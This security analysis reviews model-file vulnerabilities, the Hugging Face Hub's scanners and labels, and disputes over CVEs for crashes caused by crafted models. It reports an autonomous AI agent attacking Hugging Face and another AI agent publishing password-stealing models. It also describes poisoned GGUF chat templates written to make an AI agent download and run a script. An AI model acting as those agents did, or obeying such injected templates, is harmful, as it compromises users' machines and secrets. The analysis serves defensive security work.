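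A CVE from August 2026 fits the promise to treat models as untrusted input. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-63632* (2026) describes a bug in the code that converts a model to an older version of the format. For one kind of matrix multiplication, the converter read a table's second dimension without checking that the table had one. A crafted model with a one-dimensional table could make the converter read outside its memory and possibly crash. The bug was in every version from 1.3.0 until the maintainers fixed it in 1.22.0. TensorFlow's maintainers would call a similar bug ordinary because only a crafted model triggers it.

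It is less certain how well the code fulfills this promise. In February the maintainers had not started fuzzing the library. By August they had tests for the loader, checker, shape inference and converter, but described the work as "early stage". The release notes for ONNX 1.22.0 list many repairs to this code, including missing checks on a table's dimensions and a fix for models whose functions call each other in a circle. These repairs suggest that the maintainers take crafted models seriously, but also that the code was not very robust until recently.

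### Whether the security policy fits

The ONNX security policy states that the project "does not guarantee that models or inputs are trustworthy". It makes anyone who runs untrusted models responsible for checking their source, isolating them and limiting their resource use.

This is compatible with the assurance case because the two documents mostly cover different things. Suppose a company lets customers upload models and uses the ONNX library to check them. The maintainers aim to ensure that an uploaded file can't corrupt the memory of the program that checks it. They don't promise that the model gives correct answers or that another program can safely run it. They also don't promise that the check will finish in a reasonable time, so the company still needs the resource limits the policy recommends.

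Isolation is useful even while checking a model, because memory safety is only a goal and the library has no sandbox of its own.

The policy could be clearer about what the maintainers promise. Someone who reads only the sentence about trustworthiness might think the maintainers accept no responsibility for what a crafted model does. They promise memory safety in the assurance case, which they wrote to support an application for a security badge and which few people who download models are likely to read.

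### Weights in separate files

A model may keep its weights in a separate file, such as `weights.bin`, next to the model file. If the software doesn't check the weights file's location, a crafted model can make it load a private file instead, as in the Keras flaw with HDF5 files. HiddenLayer's *Path sanitization bypass leading to arbitrary read* (2024) describes such a flaw, scored 5.5, in ONNX 1.4.0 to 1.15.0.

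The attacker still has to get the contents back, which is easiest on a website that converts customers' models and returns the results.

ONNX's *External Data Security* explains the four kinds of check the maintainers now use. A symbolic link is a file that redirects a program to another file or folder, and a hard link is a second name for an existing file.

| How the location can lead outside the model's folder | What stops it |
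|---|---|
| It names a full path, or goes up to a parent folder | The software works out the true location and requires it to be inside the model's folder |
| It passes through a folder that is a symbolic link | The same check, because it follows links |
| The data file is itself a symbolic link | The software refuses it |
| The data file is a hard link to a private file | The software refuses any file with more than one name |
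| Someone swaps the file between the check and the opening | The software opens the file in a restricted way and checks it again |

How ONNX restricts opening a file depends on the operating system. Recent versions of Linux, FreeBSD and macOS can enforce the limit while opening the file, so the file can't be swapped between the check and the opening. On other systems, ONNX opens the file and then compares it with the one it meant to open. When ONNX saves data, it skips the early checks for both kinds of link because the file may not exist yet. It relies instead on checking the file's true location and on the restricted opening.

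Researchers found some of the gaps only after the maintainers had added checks. GitHub's *chore(deps): update dependency onnx to v1.21.0 [security]* (2026), an automated update notice, reproduces the reports. In CVE-2026-34447, ONNX checked that the location led to an ordinary file, but the C++ function it used followed symbolic links and tested the file they pointed to. In CVE-2026-34446, ONNX looked for symbolic links but not hard links. Another report describes how a link could make ONNX overwrite a file elsewhere during saving.

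The report on hard links exaggerates when it says that "a single malicious model is enough" to steal secrets, because a model file can't create a link on the victim's disk. The attacker also needs a way to create the link, such as an archive that does so when the victim unpacks it, or access to the same computer. The flaw HiddenLayer described was easier to exploit because the crafted model needed only a misleading location.

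The other details about external data can also be hostile. Suppose a data file holds 40,000 bytes, and the model asks for a table of 10,000 bytes starting at byte 35,000:

- end of the table: 35,000 + 10,000 = 45,000
- end of the file: 40,000

ONNX now refuses a model that states an excessive length for its external data, before reading any of that data. Without this check, a model could state a length of 9 petabytes and ONNX would try to reserve that much memory, according to OSV's *GHSA-538c-55jv-c5g9*. ONNX also used to accept any labels a model attached to external data, so a crafted model could overwrite internal properties of a Python object. It now accepts only five labels, including location, position and length, and rejects negative numbers.

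These problems received the identifier CVE-2026-34445 in spring 2026, when the draft assurance case still listed resource exhaustion as a threat. Under the August version, a new bug that only uses up memory might not count as a vulnerability, but the maintainers have kept the check that prevents CVE-2026-34445.

### Different rules for symbolic links

onnx-ir, a library for inspecting and changing ONNX models, allows symbolic links to files inside the model's folder. The ONNX project's reason is that people use such links legitimately, for example to share one file of weights between several models. A link to a private file outside the folder still fails.

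This rule seems reasonable, since a link that stays inside the folder gives an attacker nothing new. onnx-ir has a different weakness, a short gap between checking a file and opening it. Someone who can change files on the computer then could swap in a link. The developers plan to fix this.

A bigger risk for ordinary users is that onnx-ir skips all these checks unless the program specifies the model's folder, and that setting is empty by default. The developers did this on purpose, because a programmer who builds a model by hand chooses the locations, and because the library may read a model before the folder is known. But a programmer who forgets the setting gets no protection from a stranger's model. Keras had a similar problem when it treated an unset safe mode as "off".

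ONNX Runtime has its own code and rules for external data. The release notes for version 1.24.2 mention support for symbolic links in the Hugging Face cache. That cache keeps the real files in one folder and puts links to them in another, so a runtime that refused every link would reject ordinary downloads.

ONNX Runtime had its own version of the flaw HiddenLayer reported in ONNX. According to the security company Aikido (2026), versions 1.21.0 to 1.24.0 accepted external data from anywhere on the disk, and Microsoft fixed this in 1.24.1. Aikido published its entry in February 2026, two years after HiddenLayer's advisory.

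### A warning that the caller switched off

The ONNX library could also download models, using a function called `onnx.hub.load`. By default it used the project's own collection. If a program named another collection on GitHub, the function warned that the source was not trusted and asked whether to continue. A programmer could turn this off:

`model = onnx.hub.load("resnet50", repo="someone/models", silent=True)`

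With `silent=True`, the function skipped both the warning and the question. In March 2026 this became CVE-2026-28500. GCVE's *GHSA-HQMJ-H5C6-369M* (2026), a copy of the advisory in a public vulnerability database, describes a related weakness. The function compared each download with a fingerprint calculated from the original file, but the fingerprints came from the same collection as the model. An attacker who controlled the collection could change both, so the comparison could detect a damaged download but not a malicious one.

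Arguably, this was never a vulnerability, because the programmer chose both the source and `silent=True`, which was not the default. ONNX's documentation described the setting as "Whether to suppress the warning message if the repo is not trusted". PyTorch's maintainers likewise don't consider `weights_only=False` a vulnerability, which also behaves as they describe.

The download alone also did little harm. According to the advisory, the attacker gains access "if that model executes arbitrary code on load", which ONNX files do not normally do. In NVD's description, the attacker steals private files by combining the silent download with a separate file-handling flaw. Such a flaw, for example in how the software handles external data, would already qualify for its own CVE.

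The opposing argument is that the documentation mentioned only a warning message, but `silent=True` also stopped the function from asking for permission. Someone who wants fewer messages in a log has not necessarily agreed to accept models from any source. Programmers are especially likely to use `silent=True` in automatic jobs, where nobody is present to answer a question. A safer function would have refused an untrusted source when it couldn't ask for permission. The person who runs the program also may not be the programmer who chose the setting.

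This was a good reason to change the function, but it doesn't justify the severity scores. OSV's *CVE-2026-28500* (2026) gives 8.6, based on a serious leak of private data that needs no action by the victim. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-103* (2026) gives 9.1 because it assumes the attacker can also alter data. Both scores include harm that depends on another flaw. Debian's *CVE-2026-28500* rates it a "Minor issue", which seems closer to the actual danger.

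GitLab's *CVE-2026-28500* (2026) lists version 1.21.0 as fixed and all earlier versions as affected. The revised advisory, as GitHub reproduces it, reads "Resolved by removing the feature". NVD's entry still listed no known patched versions, so an administrator who checked only there could miss the update.

### No clear promise for ONNX Runtime

Microsoft does not appear to have published a clear statement on whether ONNX Runtime is safe to use with untrusted models, or whether a crash from a crafted model counts as a vulnerability.

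ONNX Runtime's *Custom operators* page explains how to add new operations but doesn't warn about installing libraries from untrusted sources. A developer writes the code for an operation in a separate library, and the application registers that library with the runtime. A model can then use the operation by name. A stranger's model therefore can't include its own code, but someone who also installs a library from the stranger has agreed to run the stranger's code, much like a PyTorch user who accepts a script along with the weights.

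A trusted library can also give a crafted model more code to attack. In one of the page's examples, a custom operation passes a complete second model, stored inside the ONNX file, to another runtime, OpenVINO. If the file comes from a stranger, safety depends partly on how well OpenVINO handles hostile models.

The release notes for ONNX Runtime 1.24.3 give some idea of how Microsoft classifies bugs. They list four out-of-bounds memory access bugs under "Security Fixes", including one involving "maliciously crafted" LoRA adapters, which are small files of extra weights that change how a model behaves. The ordinary bug fixes include a divide-by-zero crash and a fix to the checks on external data locations. A rule that memory corruption is a security matter and a plain crash is not would explain all of this except the external data fix, since a failure in those checks could expose private files.

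Microsoft's developers plan for hostile files. The ONNX Runtime change *Harden ORT FlatBuffer model loader against malformed buffers* protects the code that opens .ort files, the runtime's own model format. The developers wanted it to reject bad files early instead of reserving "attacker-controlled sizes" of memory. Another change, *Fix heap OOB write in EmbedLayerNormalizationShapeInference*, fixes a bug that wrote outside allocated memory while a model was loading, before anyone ran it.

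These repairs are good evidence that Microsoft doesn't simply blame the user for opening the file, but a researcher can't use them to predict which reports will lead to a public advisory. ONNX Runtime's *pypi onnxruntime 1.26.0*, a copy of later release notes, lists many fixes under the heading "Security and Reliability Hardening", which doesn't show which ones Microsoft considers vulnerabilities. Aikido listed the flaw in external data as having no CVE when it published its entry, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw.

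Other companies write their own software to read ONNX files and decide for themselves how to treat bugs in it. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA TensorRT ONNX File Parsing Heap-based Buffer Overflow Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (August 2026) described a flaw in TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for running models on its chips. TensorRT copied data from an ONNX file into a buffer without properly checking the length, so a crafted model could run an attacker's code. NVIDIA treated this as a vulnerability and released a fix.

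## Hugging Face Hub: scans, warnings and the Safe label

Most people get a stranger's model from a hub, and the Hugging Face Hub is one of the most popular. It distributes pickle files, .keras archives, GGUF files and many other formats, but it doesn't load them on the user's computer. Hugging Face therefore can't make loading safe through the Hub, but it can scan files, label them, warn visitors and take files down.

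### What Hugging Face scans

Each time someone uploads a change, Hugging Face scans every file in the repository (the folder that holds a model's files) with ClamAV, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. ClamAV is an open-source antivirus program that looks for the signatures of known malware. It "doesn't cover pickle exploits", according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, so the hub scans for those separately.

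The pickle scan lists the classes and functions that a file would import, and the hub highlights any it considers suspicious.

The scanner reads the pickle instructions without running them. This is sensible because strangers' files can also harm the hub. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it (Underhill, *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, 2026). A malicious dataset had run code in the hub's processing system, though there was no evidence that the attacker had changed any public models.

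The pickle scan's weak point is its list of suspicious names. Hugging Face says it maintains its lists "in a best-effort manner". It also contributes to picklescan, an open-source tool that uses a blacklist of dangerous functions. Zanki, a researcher at the security company ReversingLabs, called such blacklists "not scalable or adaptable", according to CyberScoop's *hugging face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) likewise objects that a complete blacklist would have to cover virtually every Python library. The company found a pickle file on the hub with dangerous imports that no scanner had flagged. Its scanner, Fickling, uses a list of permitted imports instead, much like PyTorch's restricted reader. Hugging Face suggests a similar list on its pickle page, but only as a possible solution.

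Outside companies scan files too. Guardian, from the security company Protect AI, checks pickle, Keras and other files in public repositories for known exploits, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* pages. JFrog's scanner also analyses any code it finds, because code inside a model's weights "is not always malicious", Hugging Face says.

### What happens to a flagged file

A badge beside a file shows the result of its malware scan. A file with no badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. If a scanner finds even one unsafe file, a message warns visitors about the whole repository.

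Hugging Face then advises the owner to remove the file, after which the repository "will appear back as safe". The page doesn't mention automatic removal or a block on downloads. Hugging Face also links to a demonstration repository with flagged files to show what the warnings look like.

People who download models with a line of Python may never visit the page where the warning appears. In an early study, Protect AI criticised the "lack of programmatic warning", meaning that the program downloading a file got no notice that a scanner had flagged it.

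Hugging Face takes down some malicious models when it learns of them. In November 2026 it disabled five GGUF models after a researcher exposed them, as Faisal reported in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026). A copy of one was still available from Ollama at the time.

### Models that need code from the repository

Hugging Face's transformers library contains the code for many common model designs. For these, a repository needs to supply only weights and settings. The author of a new design can put Python files in the repository as well, and name them in its config.json file. The library runs this code only if the caller allows it:

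`model = AutoModel.from_pretrained("someone/new-model", trust_remote_code=True)`

The setting is off by default. Turning it on runs a stranger's script, possibly before the library has read any weights, so storing the weights as safetensors gives no protection.

A case from 24 November 2026 shows how little a file scan may help here. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a report on JFrog's research, describes an AI agent that published models designed to steal passwords and keys. Its first model contained malicious Python files and two malicious pickle files. PyTorch's restricted mode would have stopped the pickle files. Five hours later the same account published a model that contained only code and no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and the hub showed no warning.

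Hugging Face disabled the account's 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The agent had tested the first model on its own machine, and the test sent the agent's keys to a public repository.

The setting `trust_remote_code` has an unusually clear name, from which a programmer can see that it runs code from elsewhere and that doing so requires trust. ThreatRoundup advises people to read the Python files before turning the setting on, and to pin the download to one version of the repository. Otherwise the author could replace the code after the user has checked it.

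Leaving the setting off should mean that no code from the repository runs. In July 2026, a safeguard of this kind failed because of three flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported that a malicious repository could run code on any machine that loaded it. All three got CVEs, as did the flaws in PyTorch's restricted mode.

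### Why 352,000 issues are not 352,000 attacks

According to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories by 1 April 2025. It had found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models, about seven per affected model.

An issue means that something in a file matched one of Protect AI's threat definitions. One definition covers every Lambda layer in a Keras model, whether or not its code is harmful. An issue raised for a Lambda layer therefore shows that the file could run code, but is little evidence that anyone meant harm.

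JFrog has emphasized this difference. When it joined the hub, it said its method eliminated 96% of the existing scanners' false positives. That is a vendor's figure for its own product, and it isn't the share of all warnings that were false alarms. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that JFrog's searches found around 100 worrying models, and that about a fifth opened a connection that could let an attacker control the computer. Other security researchers may have uploaded some of these models as tests.

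Düzgün ran a newer and larger scan in November 2026, described in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026). The scan covered every public model repository on the hub and found only five malicious GGUF models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total.

| Count | What the scan covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, early study | Over 400,000 models | 3,354 models with functions that can run code |
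| Protect AI, to 1 April 2025 | 4.47 million model versions | 352,000 issues in 51,700 models |
| Düzgün, 26 November 2026 | 3,273,389 repositories | 5 malicious GGUF models |

The last two results differ by a factor of about 10,000, mainly because they count different things. Düzgün looked for hidden instructions in chat templates and extra data at the end of GGUF files, so the scan gives no total for malicious pickle or Keras files. The word "victims" in the title also doesn't fit the evidence because, as Düzgün notes, the hub counts downloads, not people.

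None of these figures gives the chance that a randomly chosen model is malicious. Protect AI's is far too high for that purpose, and Düzgün's is too low. But they suggest that a user will see many more warnings than attacks, which makes the warnings tempting to ignore.

### A test with eleven files

Digregorio and colleagues tested how well the hub's scanners recognise malicious models. With Hugging Face's permission, they uploaded demonstrations of the six flaws they had found in Keras and Skops. The flaws had been public for several weeks by then. Each demonstration opened a command shell, and the researchers did not disguise them. They also uploaded five Keras models for comparison: one with a malicious Lambda layer, two with Lambda layers that did nothing and two with no Lambda layers.

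Of the four scanners, ClamAV found no issue in any of the eleven files, and picklescan labelled all of them "not a pickle". That label was wrong for one file, a pickle with the extension .skops. When the researchers changed the extension to .pkl, .pt, .h5 or .onnx, picklescan flagged the file, so it had apparently relied on the extension.

The other two scanners gave these results:

| File | Malicious? | Protect AI | JFrog | Hub's final label |
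|---|---|---|---|---|
| .keras, CVE-2025-1550 | Yes | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| .keras, CVE-2025-9906 | Yes | Suspicious | Stuck in queue | None |
| HDF5 with malicious Lambda layer, CVE-2025-9905 | Yes | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| .skops, CVE-2025-54413 | Yes | No issue | Not a model | **Safe** |
| .skops, CVE-2025-54412 | Yes | No issue | Not a model | **Safe** |
| Pickle named .skops, CVE-2025-54886 | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
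| .keras with malicious Lambda layer | Yes | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| HDF5 with harmless Lambda layer | No | Suspicious | Unsafe | **Unsafe** |
| .keras with harmless Lambda layer | No | Suspicious | Unsafe | **Unsafe** |
| HDF5 without Lambda layers | No | No issue | No issue | Safe |
| .keras without Lambda layers | No | No issue | No issue | Safe |

The hub's final label is the most severe result from any scanner. This rule helped with CVE-2025-1550, which only Protect AI caught, after it added a definition that cited the flaw as an example. But the rule also means that one scanner's false alarm is enough to label a harmless model "Unsafe". JFrog reported malicious code in the harmless Lambda layers, although its scanner is supposed to examine what such code does.

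Protect AI did worse on Lambda layers than a simple rule would have. It marked both harmless layers as suspicious and found no issue with the malicious one in the .keras file.

The two Skops files matter most. The hub labeled them "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format, so no scanner reported a problem. A user who chose Skops for its security would have seen that label on a file that could take over their computer.

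The hub labelled four of the seven malicious files "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and left one unlabelled. Eleven files are too few to estimate an error rate, and the researchers chose them to be difficult. But an attacker can choose difficult files too, and could have copied these from public descriptions.

### What has changed since

In October 2025 VirusTotal (2025), which combines the results of many antivirus products, announced that it was connecting its analysis to the Hugging Face hub and adding support for picklescan, ModelScan and another pickle scanner. These changes may catch more ordinary malware, but the hub already used picklescan, and ModelScan had missed the TensorAbuse attacks on TensorFlow.

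ClamAV has also had an update for what Hugging Face's chief technology officer, quoted by Cisco, calls "threats unique to AI models". It is unclear whether the update came before or after the test in which ClamAV found nothing.

The Skops gap may remain, since JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* does not list Skops among the formats that its Xray product scans for malicious code, which include pickle, SavedModel and GGUF. Nobody appears to have repeated the eleven-file test, so there is no good evidence on whether the labels have become more accurate.

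The five GGUF models from November 2026 suggest that scanners still miss new kinds of attack. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on them. In two of the models, the attacker put a Windows program after the last table of weights, where runtimes never read, so loading the file did not run it. A few days after the first upload, the attacker changed the chat templates so that the model began its answers with a command that would start the hidden program if the user ran it.

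The other three models had templates written to make an AI agent download and run a script. The attack works only if the user has let the agent run commands.

These attacks rely on the user, or the user's agent, doing what the model suggests. They need no bug in llama.cpp and no code that runs during loading. They are partly specific to GGUF. According to Düzgün, the safetensors loader rejects a file with extra data at the end, although a safetensors model can come with a poisoned template in a separate file.

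### Kaggle, PyTorch Hub and others

For all its gaps, Hugging Face's scanning is unusual. Digregorio and colleagues looked at five hubs and found documented scanning only there.

| Hub | Where the models are | Protection the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face Hub | On the hub | Malware and pickle scans, outside scanners |
| Kaggle Models | On the hub | Isolated online notebooks |
| PyTorch Hub | On GitHub | None |
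| TensorFlow Hub | On Kaggle since 2023 | None beyond the SavedModel format |
| Keras Hub | On the hub | None beyond the .keras format |

Kaggle lets people run models in notebooks on its own servers, which work as a sandbox and may protect people better than a scan. The sandbox doesn't protect someone who downloads the model and opens it on their own computer.

PyTorch Hub is more like a directory of GitHub repositories. The function `torch.hub.load` downloads a repository and runs its Python code for building the model. PyTorch's developers maintain an official list that people can submit models to, but the function also accepts any other public repository. Using it on a stranger's repository is much like setting `trust_remote_code=True`, but without a setting whose name makes the risk clear.

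A hub may also run checks that it doesn't document, which users can hardly take into account. For example, Zhu and colleagues tested their TensorAbuse models against a TensorFlow Hub scanner.

### Whether a warning is enough

Hugging Face writes on its pickle page that it is "your responsibility as a user to check if something is safe". This resembles TensorFlow's policy, except that Hugging Face also gives users a way to check. If a repository offers the same weights as a pickle file with a highlighted import and as a safetensors file, the warning can help a visitor choose the safetensors file, even if they don't understand the import.

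The warning works less well when there is only one file. A user who sees "Unsafe" on a Keras model must decide whether its Lambda layer is malicious or just divides by 255. Most users can't tell, and scanners from two security companies got it wrong.

Hugging Face has a fair reason not to block every flagged file. Two of the six files labelled "Unsafe" in the test were harmless, and blocking them would punish honest authors. Hugging Face could instead make its download software refuse a flagged file unless the user explicitly asked for it. Some people would override this without thinking, as some PyTorch users do with `weights_only=False`, but everyone would see the warning.

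The "Safe" label is harder to defend. Hugging Face says in its documentation that the scans are "not 100% foolproof", but the label suggests that users needn't worry, and most people surveyed by Digregorio and colleagues said that such scanning made them more comfortable. Companies may also rely on the results automatically. Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* offers a sample rule that rejects any model the hub's own scan hasn't marked "SAFE". Such a rule would have admitted both malicious Skops files in the test and rejected the two harmless Keras models with Lambda layers, based on their final labels.

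Changing the wording of the labels would fix part of this, even if the scanners stayed the same. "No known threats found" would accurately describe a clean scan, and the Skops files should have been labeled "not checked".

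## Whether crashes from crafted models deserve CVEs

A CVE describes a flaw in the software that opens a model file, whereas a label on the Hub describes a single file. Many organisations install updates in response to CVEs. Maintainers and researchers argue most about crashes, where a crafted model makes a runtime stop or corrupt its memory but nobody has shown that an attacker could take control.

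### What the rules count as a vulnerability

The CVE Program's current rules took effect on 25 August 2026. Their definition of a vulnerability covers violations of a security policy and weaknesses that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping it unaltered) or availability (keeping the software working). A crash harms availability, and the rules give "a decrease in availability of a target" as an example of a security impact. A CNA therefore can't dismiss a bug just because its only effect is a crash.

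Several narrower rules bear on model files:

- A well-documented setting should not count as a vulnerability if it is not the default and an authorised user chose it. PyTorch's `weights_only=False` is a good example.
- A CNA may also excuse a risky default, but only if it is both consistently documented and widely known.
- Deliberately malicious code is not a vulnerability. A pickle file that steals passwords is malware and can't get a CVE, but a flaw that lets it past PyTorch's restricted mode can.
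- Overwhelming a machine by brute force normally doesn't count, though the lack of a common defence may.
- A CNA must not base its decision solely on the type of technology, and the rules name artificial intelligence as an example.

None of these rules directly covers a warning not to open strangers' files. A maintainer can argue that the warning is the project's explicit security policy, so a crash from a stranger's file doesn't violate it. A researcher can answer that people expect software not to crash on a bad file, and that this expectation is an implicit policy. The rules leave such questions to the CNA's judgement, and a CNA that still can't decide after a good-faith effort should "err on the side of assignment".

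### When the maintainers refuse

The CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the software's maker, gets the first chance to assign a CVE number. If it declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, the next step depends on whether the bug is already public.

If a CNA refuses to assign a number to a public bug, a Root, which supervises a group of CNAs, decides whether the bug is a vulnerability. If it is, the Root must tell another CNA to assign a number within 72 hours of learning about the refusal. That can be a CNA of last resort, which has a broader scope than most CNAs. MITRE, which administers the CVE Program, is one.

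For a private bug, the finder has to open a dispute if the first CNA denies that it is a vulnerability. If that CNA agrees that it is a vulnerability but doesn't want to assign a CVE number, the finder can ask a CNA of last resort.

If the software's maker recognises a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree, which almost settles the matter. The maker's refusal to recognise one is much less decisive. In one case described in the minutes of the CVE Board, which manages the rules, a vendor and another CNA disagreed about a report. MITRE put them in contact, and the CNA that had raised the dispute eventually published a record.

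Anyone who disagrees with a published record can dispute it. If the CNA accepts that the disagreement is real, it adds a "disputed" tag and an explanation, and the record stays in the catalogue. An older CVE Program guide, *Process to Correct Counting Issues*, says that "one person's vulnerability is another person's security hardening opportunity". Under the program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy*, a CNA of last resort can sometimes publish a record as disputed from the start when nobody has proved that a vulnerability exists.

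Such tags are rare, according to runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), by the CVE Board member Tod Beardsley:

| Year in the CVE number | Records | Disputed in January 2026 | Rejected after a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 31,103 | 126 | 17 |
| 2024 | 38,912 | 105 | 82 |
| 2025 | 40,480 | 120 | 18 |

Only about 0.3% of the 2025 records had the tag. Beardsley suggests that most records may be basically fine, or that disputing one may be too much trouble for most people. The second explanation seems likely for volunteers, so a missing tag is weak evidence that the maintainers agree with a record.

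### The case against a number

If a model can already run code, a crash gives the attacker nothing new, since the same model could delete the user's documents. A CVE for the crash could also mislead users into thinking that strangers' models are safe to open once they install the fix.

Maintainers also say they documented that loading untrusted models is unsafe. TensorFlow's maintainers have the strictest policy, counting a memory bug as a vulnerability only if an attacker can exploit it through a benign model.

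The other objection is that these reports create work for maintainers. Someone with a fuzzing tool may need only a few minutes to produce a crash. The maintainers then have to reproduce it, work out whether anyone could exploit it, write a fix and perhaps contest the severity score. In a mailing-list discussion hosted by Openwall (2025), one participant complained about bug bounties and other incentives to "file a CVE for your CV".

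AI has made this worse. In April 2026 Stanley described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models to search for flaws. JFrog's *Vulnerability or not a Vulnerability* (2026) describes a surge of technically wrong reports and mentions that the developers of curl, a widely used download tool, ended their bug bounty because of them. Correct reports take time too, and a project with few volunteers may not have enough time to handle either kind.

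### The case for a number

Many organisations track flaws by CVE number. When CVE-2025-53630, the GGUF overflow, became public, a member of Debian's security team opened a bug report that the package's maintainers could not easily miss and asked them to include the number in the changelog. An automatic import created Red Hat's *CVE-2026-70639* (2026), a tracking entry for a model-file crash in llama.cpp, on the day the CVE came out. If the bug had been fixed quietly without a CVE, there would have been nothing to import, and Red Hat's staff might never have heard of it.

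People also routinely load models made by strangers. The Hugging Face Hub exists for sharing them, and llama.cpp would have far fewer users if everyone trained their own. Ignoring a warning against a program's main use is weaker evidence of a user's mistake than ignoring a warning against an unusual setting.

A CVE number doesn't have to mean that the maintainers were at fault. Google issued CVE-2025-9905 for Keras although its own security team had declined the report, and users learned which version to install.

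### Whether a crash gives the attacker anything new

The "nothing new" argument depends on what a malicious file can already do without a bug:

| What the software accepts | What a malicious file can do without a bug | What memory corruption adds |
|---|---|---|
| Code that runs by design, as in ordinary pickle | Run any command | Nothing |
| A graph with powerful operations, as in TensorFlow | Read and write files, use the network | Usually little |
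| Data only, as in GGUF or safetensors | Give bad answers or use up memory | Possibly control of the computer |

The argument is right for ordinary pickle files, but it fails when PyTorch loads the same file in restricted mode, which is supposed to stop the command. For computation graphs, the argument holds only if the graph can access files or the network, so it is weak for ONNX.

The argument that loading a model already counts as running untrusted code fails for data-only formats when a bug could let an attacker run code, because the file could not run code without the bug. Such bugs have the strongest case for a CVE, even when the maintainers recommend a sandbox, because a sandbox only limits what the attacker can reach once the code is running.

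A crash that gives an attacker no chance of taking control is harder to judge. On a laptop, the user loses some work and deletes the file. On a server that opens customers' models, one customer can interrupt the service for all the others. The operator can reduce the harm by opening each file in a separate process, so it is reasonable to treat such crashes as minor, though not harmless.

People often can't tell at first whether a crash can be exploited. A program that reads outside its memory may simply stop, and it can take an expert weeks to find out whether anything worse is possible. Requiring a working exploit before assigning a CVE saves maintainers from many empty reports, but it also leaves users without a warning while the expert investigates.

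### How Binutils and SQLite handle malicious files

Older projects have had the same argument about other kinds of file. GNU Binutils is a set of tools for building and examining programs. Its maintainers write in SECURITY.txt that bugs in tools that only inspect files, such as `readelf` and `objdump`, are not security bugs. They still want these tools to be robust, and they recommend using a sandbox to examine files that may be malicious.

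SQLite is a small database that keeps its data in a single file. Its developers write in *Defense Against The Dark Arts* that a malicious database file should never make it crash or corrupt memory, and that they treat any such failure as a serious bug. But they have little enthusiasm for CVEs. They say on their vulnerabilities page that outsiders write the CVEs for SQLite, and that most of the bugs they describe matter only if an attacker can run database commands or supply a database file, which few applications allow.

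llama.cpp's written policy is closer to Binutils', while its maintainers have often behaved more like SQLite's developers. The Binutils position suits a programmer who mostly inspects files from their own compiler. It suits llama.cpp less well, since most of its users open files that someone else made. The SQLite position is more useful here because it separates two questions that people tend to mix up, whether to fix the bug and whether to give it a number.

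### Ten numbers for llama.cpp

The security company Cyera spent most of a year trying to get CVE numbers for flaws in llama.cpp. On 13 July 2025, Tokarev and Itach reported the first flaw, in `llama_batch_init`, which reserves memory for a batch of input. The maintainers closed the report without a fix on 5 January 2026, six days before they narrowed their security policy.

In October 2025 the researchers also asked MITRE for CVE numbers. MITRE gave reference numbers to several of the requests but never assigned a CVE. The 72-hour limits in today's rules would not have helped if the flaws were still private. The researchers finally went to VulnCheck, a security company and CNA, which reserved ten CVE numbers in early May 2026. The records appeared in August.

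These ten flaws are not ten ways for a model file to attack llama.cpp:

| What triggers the flaw | CVEs |
|---|---|
| A model file opened in an Android app | CVE-2026-70638, CVE-2026-70639 |
| An Android app's own calls or their timing | CVE-2026-43622, CVE-2026-70640 |
| Values that a program passes to llama.cpp | CVE-2026-43627 |
| Requests to the server | CVE-2026-43628, CVE-2026-43631, CVE-2026-43632 |
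| A file of saved state on the server | CVE-2026-43629, CVE-2026-43630 |

Only the first row directly concerns crafted models, and one of its two flaws is a weak example. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-70639* (2026), a malicious, corrupt or truncated model file can crash the app because the code doesn't check that it has a usable model before running a speed test. An interrupted download could have the same effect as an attack. This looks like an ordinary bug, and the harm is that a phone app closes.

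The other, as described, is more serious. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-70638* (2026) describes a multiplication that can overflow, so the app reserves too little memory and an attacker may be able to run code. The entry lists two possible triggers, a malicious model file and a call from the app. Tokarev and Itach describe the number that causes the overflow as a parameter of the call, so a model file can probably trigger it only in an app that takes that number from the file.

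The maintainers had a good reason to close the Android reports, which arrived on 7 January 2026, because they had already replaced the old code on 17 December 2025. But llama.cpp's Android sample was meant to be copied, and Tokarev and Itach write that dozens of projects had copied it. The developers of those apps still needed to hear about the flaws. A CVE is a reasonable way to tell them, though a scanner that looks for llama.cpp by name and version may miss a copied file.

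The case for assigning CVEs is stronger for the server flaws, although model files don't trigger them. If the operator turns on a feature that unloads idle models, the server can free a model's memory while a request is still using it. In roughly one of every 100 attempts, the researchers got the server to read from an address they controlled. They didn't go on to run their own code, which would have taken more work. The maintainers also closed this report without a fix.

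On 1 June 2026 five of the ten flaws were still unpatched, so Cyera published its own patches. Debian lists what appear to be the same five as "undetermined". Cyera's article numbers the ten flaws CVE-2026-43622 to CVE-2026-43632, skipping 43625, but Debian lists only seven of those numbers. The other three flaws seem to have been published as CVE-2026-70638 to CVE-2026-70640.

### Six parser flaws without numbers

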